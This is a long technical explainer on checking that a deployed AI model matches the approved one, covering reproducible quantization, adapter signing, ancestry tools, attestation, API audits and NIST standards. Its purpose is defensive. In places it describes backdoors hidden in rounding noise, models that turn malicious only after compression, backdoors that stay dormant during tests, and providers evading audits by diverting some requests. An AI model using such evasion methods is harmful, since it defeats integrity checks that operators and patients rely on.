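Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of all five inputs, with digests for the weights and the calibration data. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed reports in a transparency log, stating whether their results matched. The hospital could then read the reports instead of repeating the conversion itself. A single honest rebuilder can expose a false copy if honest conversions always produce the same bytes.

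The hospital would also have to confirm that W came from Alder Labs. The volunteer would normally convert the developer's files to a 16-bit GGUF file before compressing them. Liu and Tsai reproduced the conversion exactly for the one model they tried it on, so verification can extend back to the developer's own release.

A looser check, which accepts a copy if it differs only slightly from a rebuild, is much weaker. In one test, an honest rebuild with different rounding changed 0.22 per cent of the weights. A verifier who doesn't know the original environment has to tolerate differences like these, so an attacker can hide edits among them. The researchers estimate that about two million small, randomly placed edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model could pass as normal variation. A targeted attack needed far fewer edits. The researchers slightly changed the weights for a single token, which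 made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

Another possible shortcut is to rebuild a random sample of blocks. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the blocks, and the verifier accepts a probability δ of missing them all, the number of blocks to open is about:

k = ln(1/δ) / f

With 0.2 per cent of blocks altered and a 5 per cent chance of missing them, k is 3.0 / 0.002, or about 1,500. (The two million scattered edits would be easier to find. They amount to almost 0.2 per cent of the weights, but each block in this calculation holds 256 weights, so they would touch about 40 per cent of the blocks. Six openings would probably find one.)

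The method fails against an attacker who changes very little. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If only 100 are altered, the verifier must open roughly 800,000 blocks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and if only one is altered, it must open 95 per cent of the model for the same chance. The verifier must also compare each opened block with the authentic original weights. If the developer published only an ordinary digest, the verifier must download the whole original to confirm that those weights are authentic, and might as well rebuild everything.

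Exact rebuilding can't show that a compressed model is safe. Researchers have made models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously only after compression. An honest conversion would reproduce that behaviour, so every rebuilder would report a match. A volunteer could also choose harmful calibration data and disclose it truthfully, and the rebuilt file would still match. The hospital should therefore test the 4-bit file and not rely on results from the 16-bit one.

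Liu and Tsai studied only llama.cpp, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They did not test popular compression methods that run on GPUs, where exact reproduction may be harder. In July 2026 a developer proposed making the reproducible compiler setting the default in llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

### Signing an adapter separately from its base

Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat than quantization. Spoczynski and Melara list random steps in training, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimisations among the obstacles to reproducing a model. The training data may also be private, as the hospital's letters would be.

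One common method of fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of extra numbers called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the model uses:

W′ = W + BA

Here B and A are thin matrices. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many.

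The hospital could therefore keep Alder Labs' signed files unchanged and sign its own adapter separately. Auditors could verify the base model against the publisher's signature and would know exactly which numbers the hospital had added. However, an adapter trained for version 1.2 may also load onto version 1.3 without an error, creating a combination nobody has tested. For this reason, Spoczynski and Melara want a cryptographic link between the adapter and its base model. The simplest way to make one is to put the base model's root digest in the adapter's signed manifest and approve the two as a pair.

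An adapter can contain a backdoor despite its small size, so it needs testing like any other change. The separation disappears if someone adds BA to W and saves the result, a common way to simplify deployment. The new weight files do not match Alder Labs' manifest. Since this merge is a fixed calculation, an outsider with both parts could in principle repeat it, subject to the same rounding problems as quantization.

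### Proving how a model was trained

A fine-tuner could instead prove that it followed a stated procedure. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private inputs. The hospital could use one to prove that it had trained a model on approved letters without disclosing the letters.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves a model came from a public starting point under a declared training program. The trainer commits to its dataset in advance, so it cannot substitute another without detection. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents proofs for each stage of LoRA training, including calculating errors and updating the weights. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove only that a model is tied to a particular authenticated dataset, not that every training step was correct.

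Akgül and colleagues consider such proofs feasible today for this kind of fine-tuning. Hardware requirements and proving times are still obstacles, since *VeriLoRA* lists reducing both as goals for later work. The proofs also would not have caught the poisoned text in DeepSeek's training data, because they do not show whether a dataset is clean.

### Comparing weights for common ancestry

Most models already on hubs have no such proofs, and many have no stated history. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face do not document a parent model. The field for naming one is optional, and nobody verifies it.

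A model's weights can provide some evidence of which model it was fine-tuned from. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays measurably close to its parent.

The technology company Cisco uses this in its Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool that compares two models. The kit first compares their configurations. If these don't settle the question, it examines five features of the weights:

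- the geometric relationships between the vectors that represent tokens;
- the distribution of those vectors' lengths;
- the small normalisation layers, which change little in fine-tuning;
- the way the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the values of a sample of corresponding weights.

The kit combines the five into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of shared origin. The score excludes the tokenizer because unrelated models often use the same one.

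The first stage should be treated with some caution. Cisco says that models with identical architecture specifications can confidently be classified as related, but it also says in the same announcement that a configuration file cannot show whether weights were copied or trained independently. Anyone relying on a match should check that the tool compared the weights.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. Help Net Security reports an accuracy of 96.4 per cent, a precision of 98.1 per cent (the share of reported matches that were right) and a recall of 94.6 per cent (the share of related pairs it found). These figures imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers, but this explains the missed pairs better than the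 false match.

A single false match matters more when the kit searches a database. If the kit wrongly matched one unrelated model in 56, a search of Cisco's database of about 150 base models would return two or three false matches on average. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco chose difficult pairs for its test, but a match from a search is only a reason to investigate further.

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can also rearrange its weights. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so a person can renumber them, moving their incoming and outgoing weights together, without changing what the model computes. A direct comparison of weights may then find no resemblance. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this by multiplying the two matrices on either side of the renumbered units:

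M = W_out W_in

If P is the matrix that renumbers the units, the altered model has weight matrices P W_in and W_out Pᵀ. Their product, W_out Pᵀ P W_in, still equals M because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Independently trained models share some structure in M, so the method subtracts that part and compares the remainder.

On small test models, this method separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly, and it gave the same scores after rearrangement. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated. It works only when the two models have the same number of layers and the same width, and it cannot show which model came first.

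Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) state the uncertainty more exactly in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Under certain assumptions about design and training, their test calculates the probability that two independently trained models would look at least as similar as the pair being tested. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

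### Why similarity is weaker than a matching digest

A matching digest shows that two files are identical, but a high similarity score shows only that two models probably have a common ancestor, which a copy with a backdoor would also have. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and its full-precision parent, and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. A malicious copy that differed from an honest one in only a tiny fraction of its parameters would probably score about as high. The score could help the hospital find models derived from a flawed base, but it would not show that the volunteer's copy is faithful.

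The result also depends on a threshold and on which models the tool compares. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The correlation was hard to interpret without the range for unrelated models, which was roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir treat the dispute as a reason for caution, so their tool reports that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

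*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position after studying NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Qwen. Qwen models made up 20.9 per cent of the models most similar to those, compared with 12.0 per cent of the whole catalogue. The paper treats this as support for the documented history but not proof of it, because shared designs and data can also make models similar.

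Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution sets a standard of evidence for claims that one model derives from another. Cisco accepts official documentation that names the parent, a direct check such as a matching hash or a reproducible conversion script, or a recognised third-party analysis. In doubtful cases it treats the two models as unrelated, because a false accusation of copying can do serious harm. That default suits a licensing dispute, but a hospital searching for descendants of a backdoored model should treat doubtful cases as related, since checking one extra model takes little effort.

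Sources disagree about which models count as "derived" from another. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an older one. Cisco's standard counts the new model as a descendant, but Thakur and Khoury do not, because it inherits no weights. The disagreement matters for security because some backdoors can pass to the new model through the older model's answers, and comparing the two models' weights may not reveal that they are related.

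### Which changes should need fresh approval

An organisation that approves models has to decide how much a model may change before the approval lapses. The strictest rule is to require a new approval for every new digest. Staff can apply this rule without judging whether a change is important, and an auditor can check it automatically. But the hospital's doctors would have to read another 400 draft summaries even if the only change was that the same weights were divided into 15 files instead of 30.

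A second approach bases the amount of retesting on the type of change. Reformatting would need no new tests if the tensor digests stayed the same, quantization would need a short set, and fine-tuning would need the full set. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a whole system after a substantial modification. But the type of change is a poor guide to its effect, since a light fine-tune may do almost nothing and heavy quantization can weaken a model's safeguards. The hospital may also have to rely on the supplier to say which change was made.

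Others would judge the changed model by its behaviour and keep the approval if its test scores stay within agreed limits. This focuses effort on changes that could affect patients. It also gives an attacker a clear goal, since a backdoor that stays dormant during the tests will pass them.

| Change | Any new digest | Type of change | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, fewer files | New approval | No new tests if tensor digests match | Approval stands |
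| 4-bit copy | New approval | Short tests | Approval stands if scores stay within limits |
| New adapter | New approval | Full tests | Approval stands if scores stay within limits |
| New system prompt | New approval only if the rule covers the prompt | Depends on the list of types | Approval stands if scores stay within limits |

The last row matters because system prompts, hosting changes and connections to outside documents can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, as Chang and colleagues point out. A rule based only on the model's files would miss all of these changes.

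The hospital would do best to separate recording a change from testing it. It would give every new digest, including a prompt's, its own registry entry and a named approver, so that no file ran under another file's approval. The amount of testing would then depend on the evidence. A reformatted copy with matching tensor digests could be approved the same day. A 4-bit copy that rebuilders had reproduced exactly would need accuracy and safeguard tests, and one that nobody could reproduce would need the same scrutiny as a model from an unknown publisher.

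Urgent repairs need an exception. If Alder Labs corrects a dangerous flaw in the chat template, waiting five weeks for a full test would keep the flawed version in use. The hospital could instead give the correction a provisional approval that expires after a few days, while its doctors repeat the tests.

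## How to show which model is running

The hospital approved the model files with root digest 9f2c41d7…, and its test results apply only to those files. It still has to make sure that servers GPU-3 and GPU-4 load them, and it can check this itself because it controls the servers. An outside auditor needs evidence that the hospital could not have faked. A customer who rents a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a remote service, sees only the model's answers.

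### The operator's own check

The hospital's servers already recompute the digests before each load. An operator can build this check into the serving software so that it does not start if the digests don't match.

Many organisations run models on Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages programs across a group of machines. It runs programs packaged as container images, and an operator can set it to reject any image that lacks an approved signature. This rule usually doesn't cover model files because they are not in the image. A helper program downloads them after Kubernetes has accepted the job.

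*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), by independent researcher Georgii Kliukovkin, compares four ways of delivering a model in KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes. In two of them, the helper program fetches the files, so a check made before the download cannot cover them. In the other two, someone first packages the model as a container image, and the deployment request refers to that image. If the reference is a digest, Kubernetes can check it in advance, although current checking tools may need extra configuration.

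Kliukovkin also measured how much time hashing adds to a download. He used one cloud machine with 32 GB of memory and files of random data the same size as the 16-bit weights of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives median times for the two larger sizes.

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
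| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because one processor core can hash data faster than the disk and network supply it. Hashing the 140 GB file afterwards added 53 per cent to the time, or about 20 minutes. The file did not fit in memory, so the program had to read it from disk again, at about 118 MB per second. The earlier estimate of seven minutes for the hospital's model was based on faster disks.

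Packaging the model as an image makes later starts much faster. A 140 GB model already stored on the machine was ready in 11.7 seconds, while downloading it again took about 41 minutes. No program could read 140 GB from that disk in 11.7 seconds, so a start this fast cannot include a check of the whole model and relies on nobody having altered the stored copy since it was downloaded.

For ordinary downloads, enforcing publishers' signatures is still manual. The closest existing tool that Kliukovkin found, from the Sigstore project, adds a verification step only to jobs that an administrator has labelled, and it cannot require a particular digest.

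Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's helper program check the model. The hospital would put its approved digest in the deployment request, and could also require a signature from a named publisher. In strict mode, any failure would stop the model from starting, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking software. This strictness is necessary because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass the signature check by deleting the signature. However, it would also let the same attacker keep the hospital's model offline by damaging the files. A warning mode would record the problem and start the model anyway. Kliukovkin regards this mode as a temporary aid for organisations changing over, not as a security control.

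The proposal was still under review when he wrote. He is its author and built two of the delivery methods he studied, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he has published his data and test software. He did not test delivery across several machines or measure how long it takes to verify signatures.

### Between the check and the use

In Kliukovkin's design, the helper checks the files once and leaves them on storage that several containers in the same job can share. Another container, or an administrator who can run commands inside the job, could alter them after the check. If the serving program crashes and restarts automatically, it reads the files again without a new check. The flaws in Intel's example code and Hugging Face's Diffusers library had the same cause, a delay between checking something and using it.

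A similar delay creates a risk when a model is requested by name. A checking tool might look up "latest" and find an approved version, but an attacker could point the name at another one before the download begins. The hospital avoids this by requesting the model by its digest. It can also give the serving program read-only access to the files, repeat the check at intervals, or hash the weights once they are in GPU memory, as Gan and Ghodsi propose.

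None of these measures works against someone who administers the whole machine, because that person can replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. For the same reason, a log from the hospital's own servers will not convince an auditor who doubts the hospital.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the evidence comes from the chip maker's hardware rather than the operator's software. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to stop the machine's administrator from reading or changing its contents. The processor can sign a statement of what software started there. Running sensitive work in such an area is called confidential computing.

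Suppose the hospital runs its model on machines that belong to a cloud company, and wants proof that the company has not replaced it. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The hospital sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. This prevents the company from replaying an old report.
2. The processor hashes the software as it starts in the protected area. The result is called the measurement.
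3. The CPU signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and a public key that the protected software has just created. If the model runs on a GPU, the GPU signs a report about its own identity, firmware and security settings.
4. The hospital checks that each signature leads through valid certificates to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked those certificates, and that the report contains the right challenge.
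5. The hospital compares the measurement with its list of accepted values. If everything matches, it encrypts its requests so that only the holder of the key in the report can read them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The public key connects the report to the answers. Without it, the company could attest one machine and answer from another.

So far the hospital has proof of which software started, but not of which model it loaded. The software usually loads the weights after the processor has taken the measurement. If the company attests a standard serving program that accepts any folder of weights, the measurement will be the same for Alder-70B-Instruct and for a model a tenth of its size.

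The proof covers the model only if the hardware's signature also covers the model's digest. The measured software can contain the expected digest, 9f2c41d7…, and stop if the model files do not match it. Alternatively, it can hash whatever it loads and include that hash in the signed report for the hospital to compare with its registry. In both cases the signed report should also cover the digest of the system prompt.

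Both arrangements depend on the software hashing the model correctly, so someone has to review the source code and confirm that it produces the accepted measurement. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes among the requirements for attestation.

They also measured how much protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15 per cent. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to a busy service, output fell by 3 per cent, though users waited 16 per cent longer for the first token. The results might differ for a larger model spread over several GPUs.

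Another difficulty is that each software update changes the measurement, so customers would have to keep revising their lists of accepted values. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, describes this as a possible barrier to adoption. The draft proposes that a broker check the evidence and give the software a stable identity document, so that customers notice no change. Customers would then depend on the broker to notice if the model had changed.

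### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the preview standard for encrypted weights, uses attestation to protect a publisher from its customer. Suppose Alder Labs sold the hospital an encrypted model. The hospital's protected software would request a single-use challenge from a key broker, and the hardware would sign a report containing the challenge, the measurement and a new public key. After checking the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, the broker would encrypt the decryption key so that only that software could use it. If anything failed to match, the broker would withhold the key.

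This gives Alder Labs evidence about where its weights can run. The hospital learns less, because a key that unlocks a model does not show that the model is the one its doctors tested. To check that, the hospital would still need to compare the decrypted files with its approved digests.

The standard has 91 public conformance checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic check. Help Net Security reports that the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. Passing the checks therefore shows only that the code handles sample evidence as written, not that a particular chip is genuine, that a server is configured correctly, or that the weights stay protected in its memory.

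OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company that created the standard, and a customer would still need to test its own machines. Physical attacks on confidential-computing chips have been documented, so attestation offers less assurance when the party under suspicion has the machine in its own building.

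An auditor who arrives months later needs a record of the attestation. In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a common format for hardware-backed evidence of what software ran, which policies it enforced and which tools an AI agent used. The company has contributed the format to the Linux Foundation. It points out that having a model's weights does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified. A common format makes evidence easier to exchange, but the record would not identify the model if the measurement left out the model's digest.

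In an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif proposes giving each deployed model its own key to sign every output. The signature could link a discharge summary to the specific copy of the model that produced it. However, a provider that controlled the key could sign text from a cheaper model with it, so the hardware would have to keep the key inside the attested software.

### Comparing an API's answers with a trusted copy

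Now suppose the hospital rents Alder-70B-Instruct through an API and the provider offers no attestation. The provider could save money by running a smaller model or a compressed copy, or might send requests to another model when demand is high. Because Alder Labs publishes the weights, the hospital can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the hospital needs a statistical test to compare them.

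Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. In their basic experiment, the tester uses 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, with at most 50 tokens in each answer. The test compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates:

D = A(trusted, trusted) + A(API, API) − 2 × A(trusted, API)

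A is the average number of matching positions for pairs of answers from the two named sources. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the API match at 14, and a pair with one answer from each source matches at 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sources were running the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero.

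To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can mix the two sets of answers, divide them at random and calculate D again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random divisions give a value of 6 or more, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same. An honest provider would then fail about one test in 20.

At that setting the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across compressed and watermarked models. (Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text.) The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues swapped in a different model, the test always detected it, except for some swaps within the Llama family. It detected the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 standing in for the 70-billion version only 75 per cent of the time, and a provider might well make that kind of swap to save money.

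In the summer of 2024, they applied a stricter version, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, to 31 commercial services offering Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar in API fees. Eleven services differed from Meta's published weights, including all four from the AI search company Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

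These results do not show that any provider cheated. Compression, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings could each produce a difference, and the providers may have changed their services since. Together AI passed every test although it had disclosed using quantization. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

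Cai and colleagues tested how well such methods work when a provider tries to avoid detection. When 20 per cent of the answers came from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original, the equality test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. With smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20 per cent of the time even when every answer came from the copy, well below the rate Gao and colleagues reported. Part of the difference may be because Cai and colleagues set the threshold by random shuffling, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce the detection rate.

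Other tests did worse:

- Software trained to recognise a model's writing style scored between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent at telling compressed copies from originals, where guessing scores 50.
- Asking a model its name revealed at most its family and developer. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the answer.
- Benchmark scores barely moved after compression. On one set of difficult science questions, the compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the original. A provider could also recognise well-known questions and send only those to the real model.
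- With random choice turned off, two Llama and Gemma models on commercial services never exactly matched local copies across 100 questions. Exact matching would therefore have accused every provider.

Log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model, provide a stronger signal. However, the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not return log probabilities.

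Newer tests try to distinguish model substitution from legitimate changes in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that, with 80 queries, its method flagged 78 per cent of substitutions and only 8 per cent of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. But it also flagged 61 per cent of changes in how much reasoning the same model did before answering. A customer would therefore have to ask about those settings before accusing the provider of substitution.

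*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses relays, the intermediaries that pass requests on to other companies' models. Diverting a share of requests was the tactic that defeated the earlier test, and the paper's method is designed to estimate that share.

Compression is still hard to detect in the smallest models, even when the provider cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a method in which the provider releases compact summaries and a verifier compares them with those of the 16-bit model. The method worked well for three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, it detected an 8-bit copy in 11 per cent of tests on mathematics and 4 per cent of tests on code.

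### Re-running an answer

An auditor can learn much more if the provider discloses the random numbers behind an answer. A model gives every possible next token a score. A common sampling method adds random noise g, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest (score_i + T × g_i)

Computers generate the noise from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, weights and settings, an auditor should get almost the same totals as the provider.

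*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this. The auditor runs the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and records how far each token's total falls below the highest total at that position. For example, the trusted copy might give "discharged" a total of 14.2, "sent" 14.1 and "moved" 11.0. If the provider returned "sent", the gap is only 0.1 and rounding could explain it. A gap of 3.2 for "moved" would be suspicious, especially if similar gaps appeared throughout the answer.

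More than 98 per cent of tokens normally matched exactly. The test distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of a short letter. A smaller change, storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the basic version of the test could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the auditor's equipment matched the provider's, but not when honest providers might use different GPUs.

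The provider does no extra computation, and the auditor can process a finished answer faster than the provider generated it. The auditor can also select ordinary answers after they have been generated, so the provider cannot get by with being honest only during tests. The customer should choose the seed or have the provider fix it in advance. Otherwise a dishonest provider could search for a seed that makes a false answer look plausible.

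A related method can detect a 4-bit copy from only two tokens. The provider sends a short fingerprint of the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, and the auditor computes its own to compare. But as Karvonen and colleagues explain, a provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and send a fingerprint that matches perfectly. The method therefore shows only that the model processed the text, and the auditor still needs the seed to show that the model wrote it.

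Both methods allow for small rounding differences, which can arise when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same request, run 1,000 times on a Qwen model with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that most of this variation is predictable. Cankaya got results identical in every bit by fixing the type of GPU, the software versions, the compression format, how the work was divided among GPUs and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests normally changes while a service is running, so the provider would need to record one extra whole number per step of the calculation. If it recorded a false value, the auditor's result would usually differ from the provider's.

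The exception was some software for compressed models that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, also reports that four of 20 repeated runs on one GPU gave different text. It attributes this to the order of operations but does not identify the software responsible.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the calculations of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. An auditor could therefore check an answer without owning the same GPU. His main concern is agreements between rival states, where a government might hide extra computation by blaming discrepancies on rounding error. For a hospital, small discrepancies are probably acceptable.

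Exact checking also requires both sides to use the same implementation. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each give the same result on every run and still give different results from each other.

### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof could let an auditor check which model is running without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the provider's hardware.

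The obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that spent 986 seconds preparing the commitment, then 803 seconds proving one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A long answer can need thousands of steps.

The largest model in the recent work is Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which *Seal, Then Sample* handles by proving only a sample of the model's layers. In the single run it reports, registering the model took 5.4 hours, one inference took 13.9 hours, and checking the proof took 46 seconds on a CPU. All but about 22 minutes of the inference time went on recording the model's calculations in whole numbers. The method is far too slow for drafting letters for now, but faster software for that step could reduce the total considerably.

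The proof also applies to a version of the model whose weights the system has converted to whole numbers, and the hospital would have to approve that version separately from the 16-bit files. Because a commitment differs from an ordinary file digest, someone would also have to confirm that the commitment represents the approved model.

The hospital needs the digest check for its own servers and can add attestation if auditors ask for it. If it rents the model through an API, it should ask for attestation or a shared seed in the contract, because a provider can evade tests that use only the model's answers.

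| Method | What it proves | To whom | Cost | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest check at loading | The files matched the approved ones when the software read them | The operator | Under 0.1 per cent of download time if done during the download | The machine, its administrators and the approved digest |
| Remote attestation | Which software started and, if the signed report covers the digest, which model it loaded | Anyone who can check the signed report | 3 to 16 per cent slower in one test of a small model | The chip maker, the reviewed software and the machine's physical security |
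| Comparing answers | The API probably differs from a trusted copy; a pass does not prove they are the same | A customer with access to a trusted copy | Under a dollar in API fees per audit in 2024, plus running the copy | The trusted copy, and that the provider treats test requests like any others |
| Re-running with a shared seed | The answer is close to what the claimed model and settings would produce | An auditor with the weights and the seed | No extra computation for the provider; one pass through the model for the auditor | The trusted copy, and that the provider did not choose the seed afterwards |
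| Exact re-running | The calculation matches to the last bit | An auditor with the weights and a full record of the hardware and software | One extra number per step for the provider; matching hardware or an emulator for the auditor | The auditor's own copy and software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the answer, with some risk of error if the proof samples layers | Anyone with the commitment | 13.9 hours per inference for a 70-billion-parameter model | The cryptography, and the link between the commitment and the approved model |

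## What NIST has set down and what it has been asked to do

A buyer that wants to require a supplier to check the integrity of its models needs an agreed document to cite. In the United States, many of the computer security documents that buyers cite come from NIST. It has published standards for hashing and signing, a catalogue of security controls and several documents on AI, some of which are still drafts.

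### What NIST can require

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. It cannot inspect a company's servers, fine a developer or take a model off the market. Its documents become binding only when someone with the necessary authority adopts them.

NIST's most binding publications are the Federal Information Processing Standards, or FIPS. NIST develops them, and the Secretary of Commerce issues them under section 11331 of title 40 of the US Code. Some are compulsory for federal agencies, which cannot waive them. Systems that handle national security information have separate rules.

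NIST's Special Publications (SP) and Interagency Reports (IR) are guidelines. The control catalogue SP 800-53 has more force than the rest because a 2006 standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to choose their security controls from it.

Suppose a private hospital and a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital both ran Alder-70B-Instruct. The veterans' hospital is part of a federal agency, so it must use NIST's approved algorithms and select controls from the catalogue. The private hospital doesn't have to do either unless a law, an insurer or a contract requires it.

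A White House order can make a NIST guideline binding, and a later order can undo that. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect statements from software suppliers confirming that they followed practices in SP 800-218, NIST's guide to secure software development. In January 2026 it withdrew that instruction and left each agency to set its own terms.

### Hash and signature standards

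FIPS 180-4 and FIPS 202 specify the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families of hash functions. An agency that relies on hashing to protect sensitive information must use an approved function. The SHA-256 digests in the invented hospital's registry would qualify. BLAKE3, which Sigstore's library also offers, is faster but not approved, so the veterans' hospital could not use it for this purpose. FIPS 180-4 still includes SHA-1, but in December 2022 NIST told agencies to stop using it by the end of 2030.

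NIST already has an approved method for hashing very large files on many processor cores at once. SP 800-185, from 2016, defines ParallelHash, which cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block separately and then hashes the list of digests. With one-megabyte blocks, the hospital's 140 GB of weights would produce 140,000 digests of 32 bytes, so the final step would hash only about 4.5 MB. The publisher and the user must agree on the block size, because a different one gives a different result. Sentry's Merkle trees and lattice sums serve the same purpose but are not NIST standards, even when they use an approved hash function.

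FIPS 186-5, published in February 2023, covers RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing library uses elliptic curves when it signs with a key pair. A large quantum computer could break both kinds of signature.

NIST published two quantum-resistant signature standards on 13 August 2024. FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, whose security rests on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). FIPS 205 defines SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on the strength of a hash function, so it would remain secure if someone solved the lattice problems. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, compared with 3,309 for the middle version of ML-DSA and 7,856 for the smallest version of SLH-DSA. The larger signatures can slow down a website that makes thousands of connections a second, but they make no practical difference when added to a 140 GB model.

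In November 2024, NIST proposed in draft IR 8547 that agencies stop using RSA and elliptic-curve signatures altogether after 2035. Model publishers have reason to switch earlier because investigators may need to check a release years after the publisher signed it. If someone in 2040 could work out Alder Labs' old private key, they could sign an altered version 1.2 and pass it off as the original. The altered file still wouldn't match the digest the hospital recorded. The best known quantum attack would cut the work of finding a second file with the same SHA-256 digest from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. A publisher can therefore protect its old releases by signing their existing digests again with a new key.

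### The control catalogue

The FIPS specify how to hash and sign, but not what an organisation should hash or sign. SP 800-53 covers that. It is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and optional additions called enhancements. Many contain blanks for the organisation to fill in.

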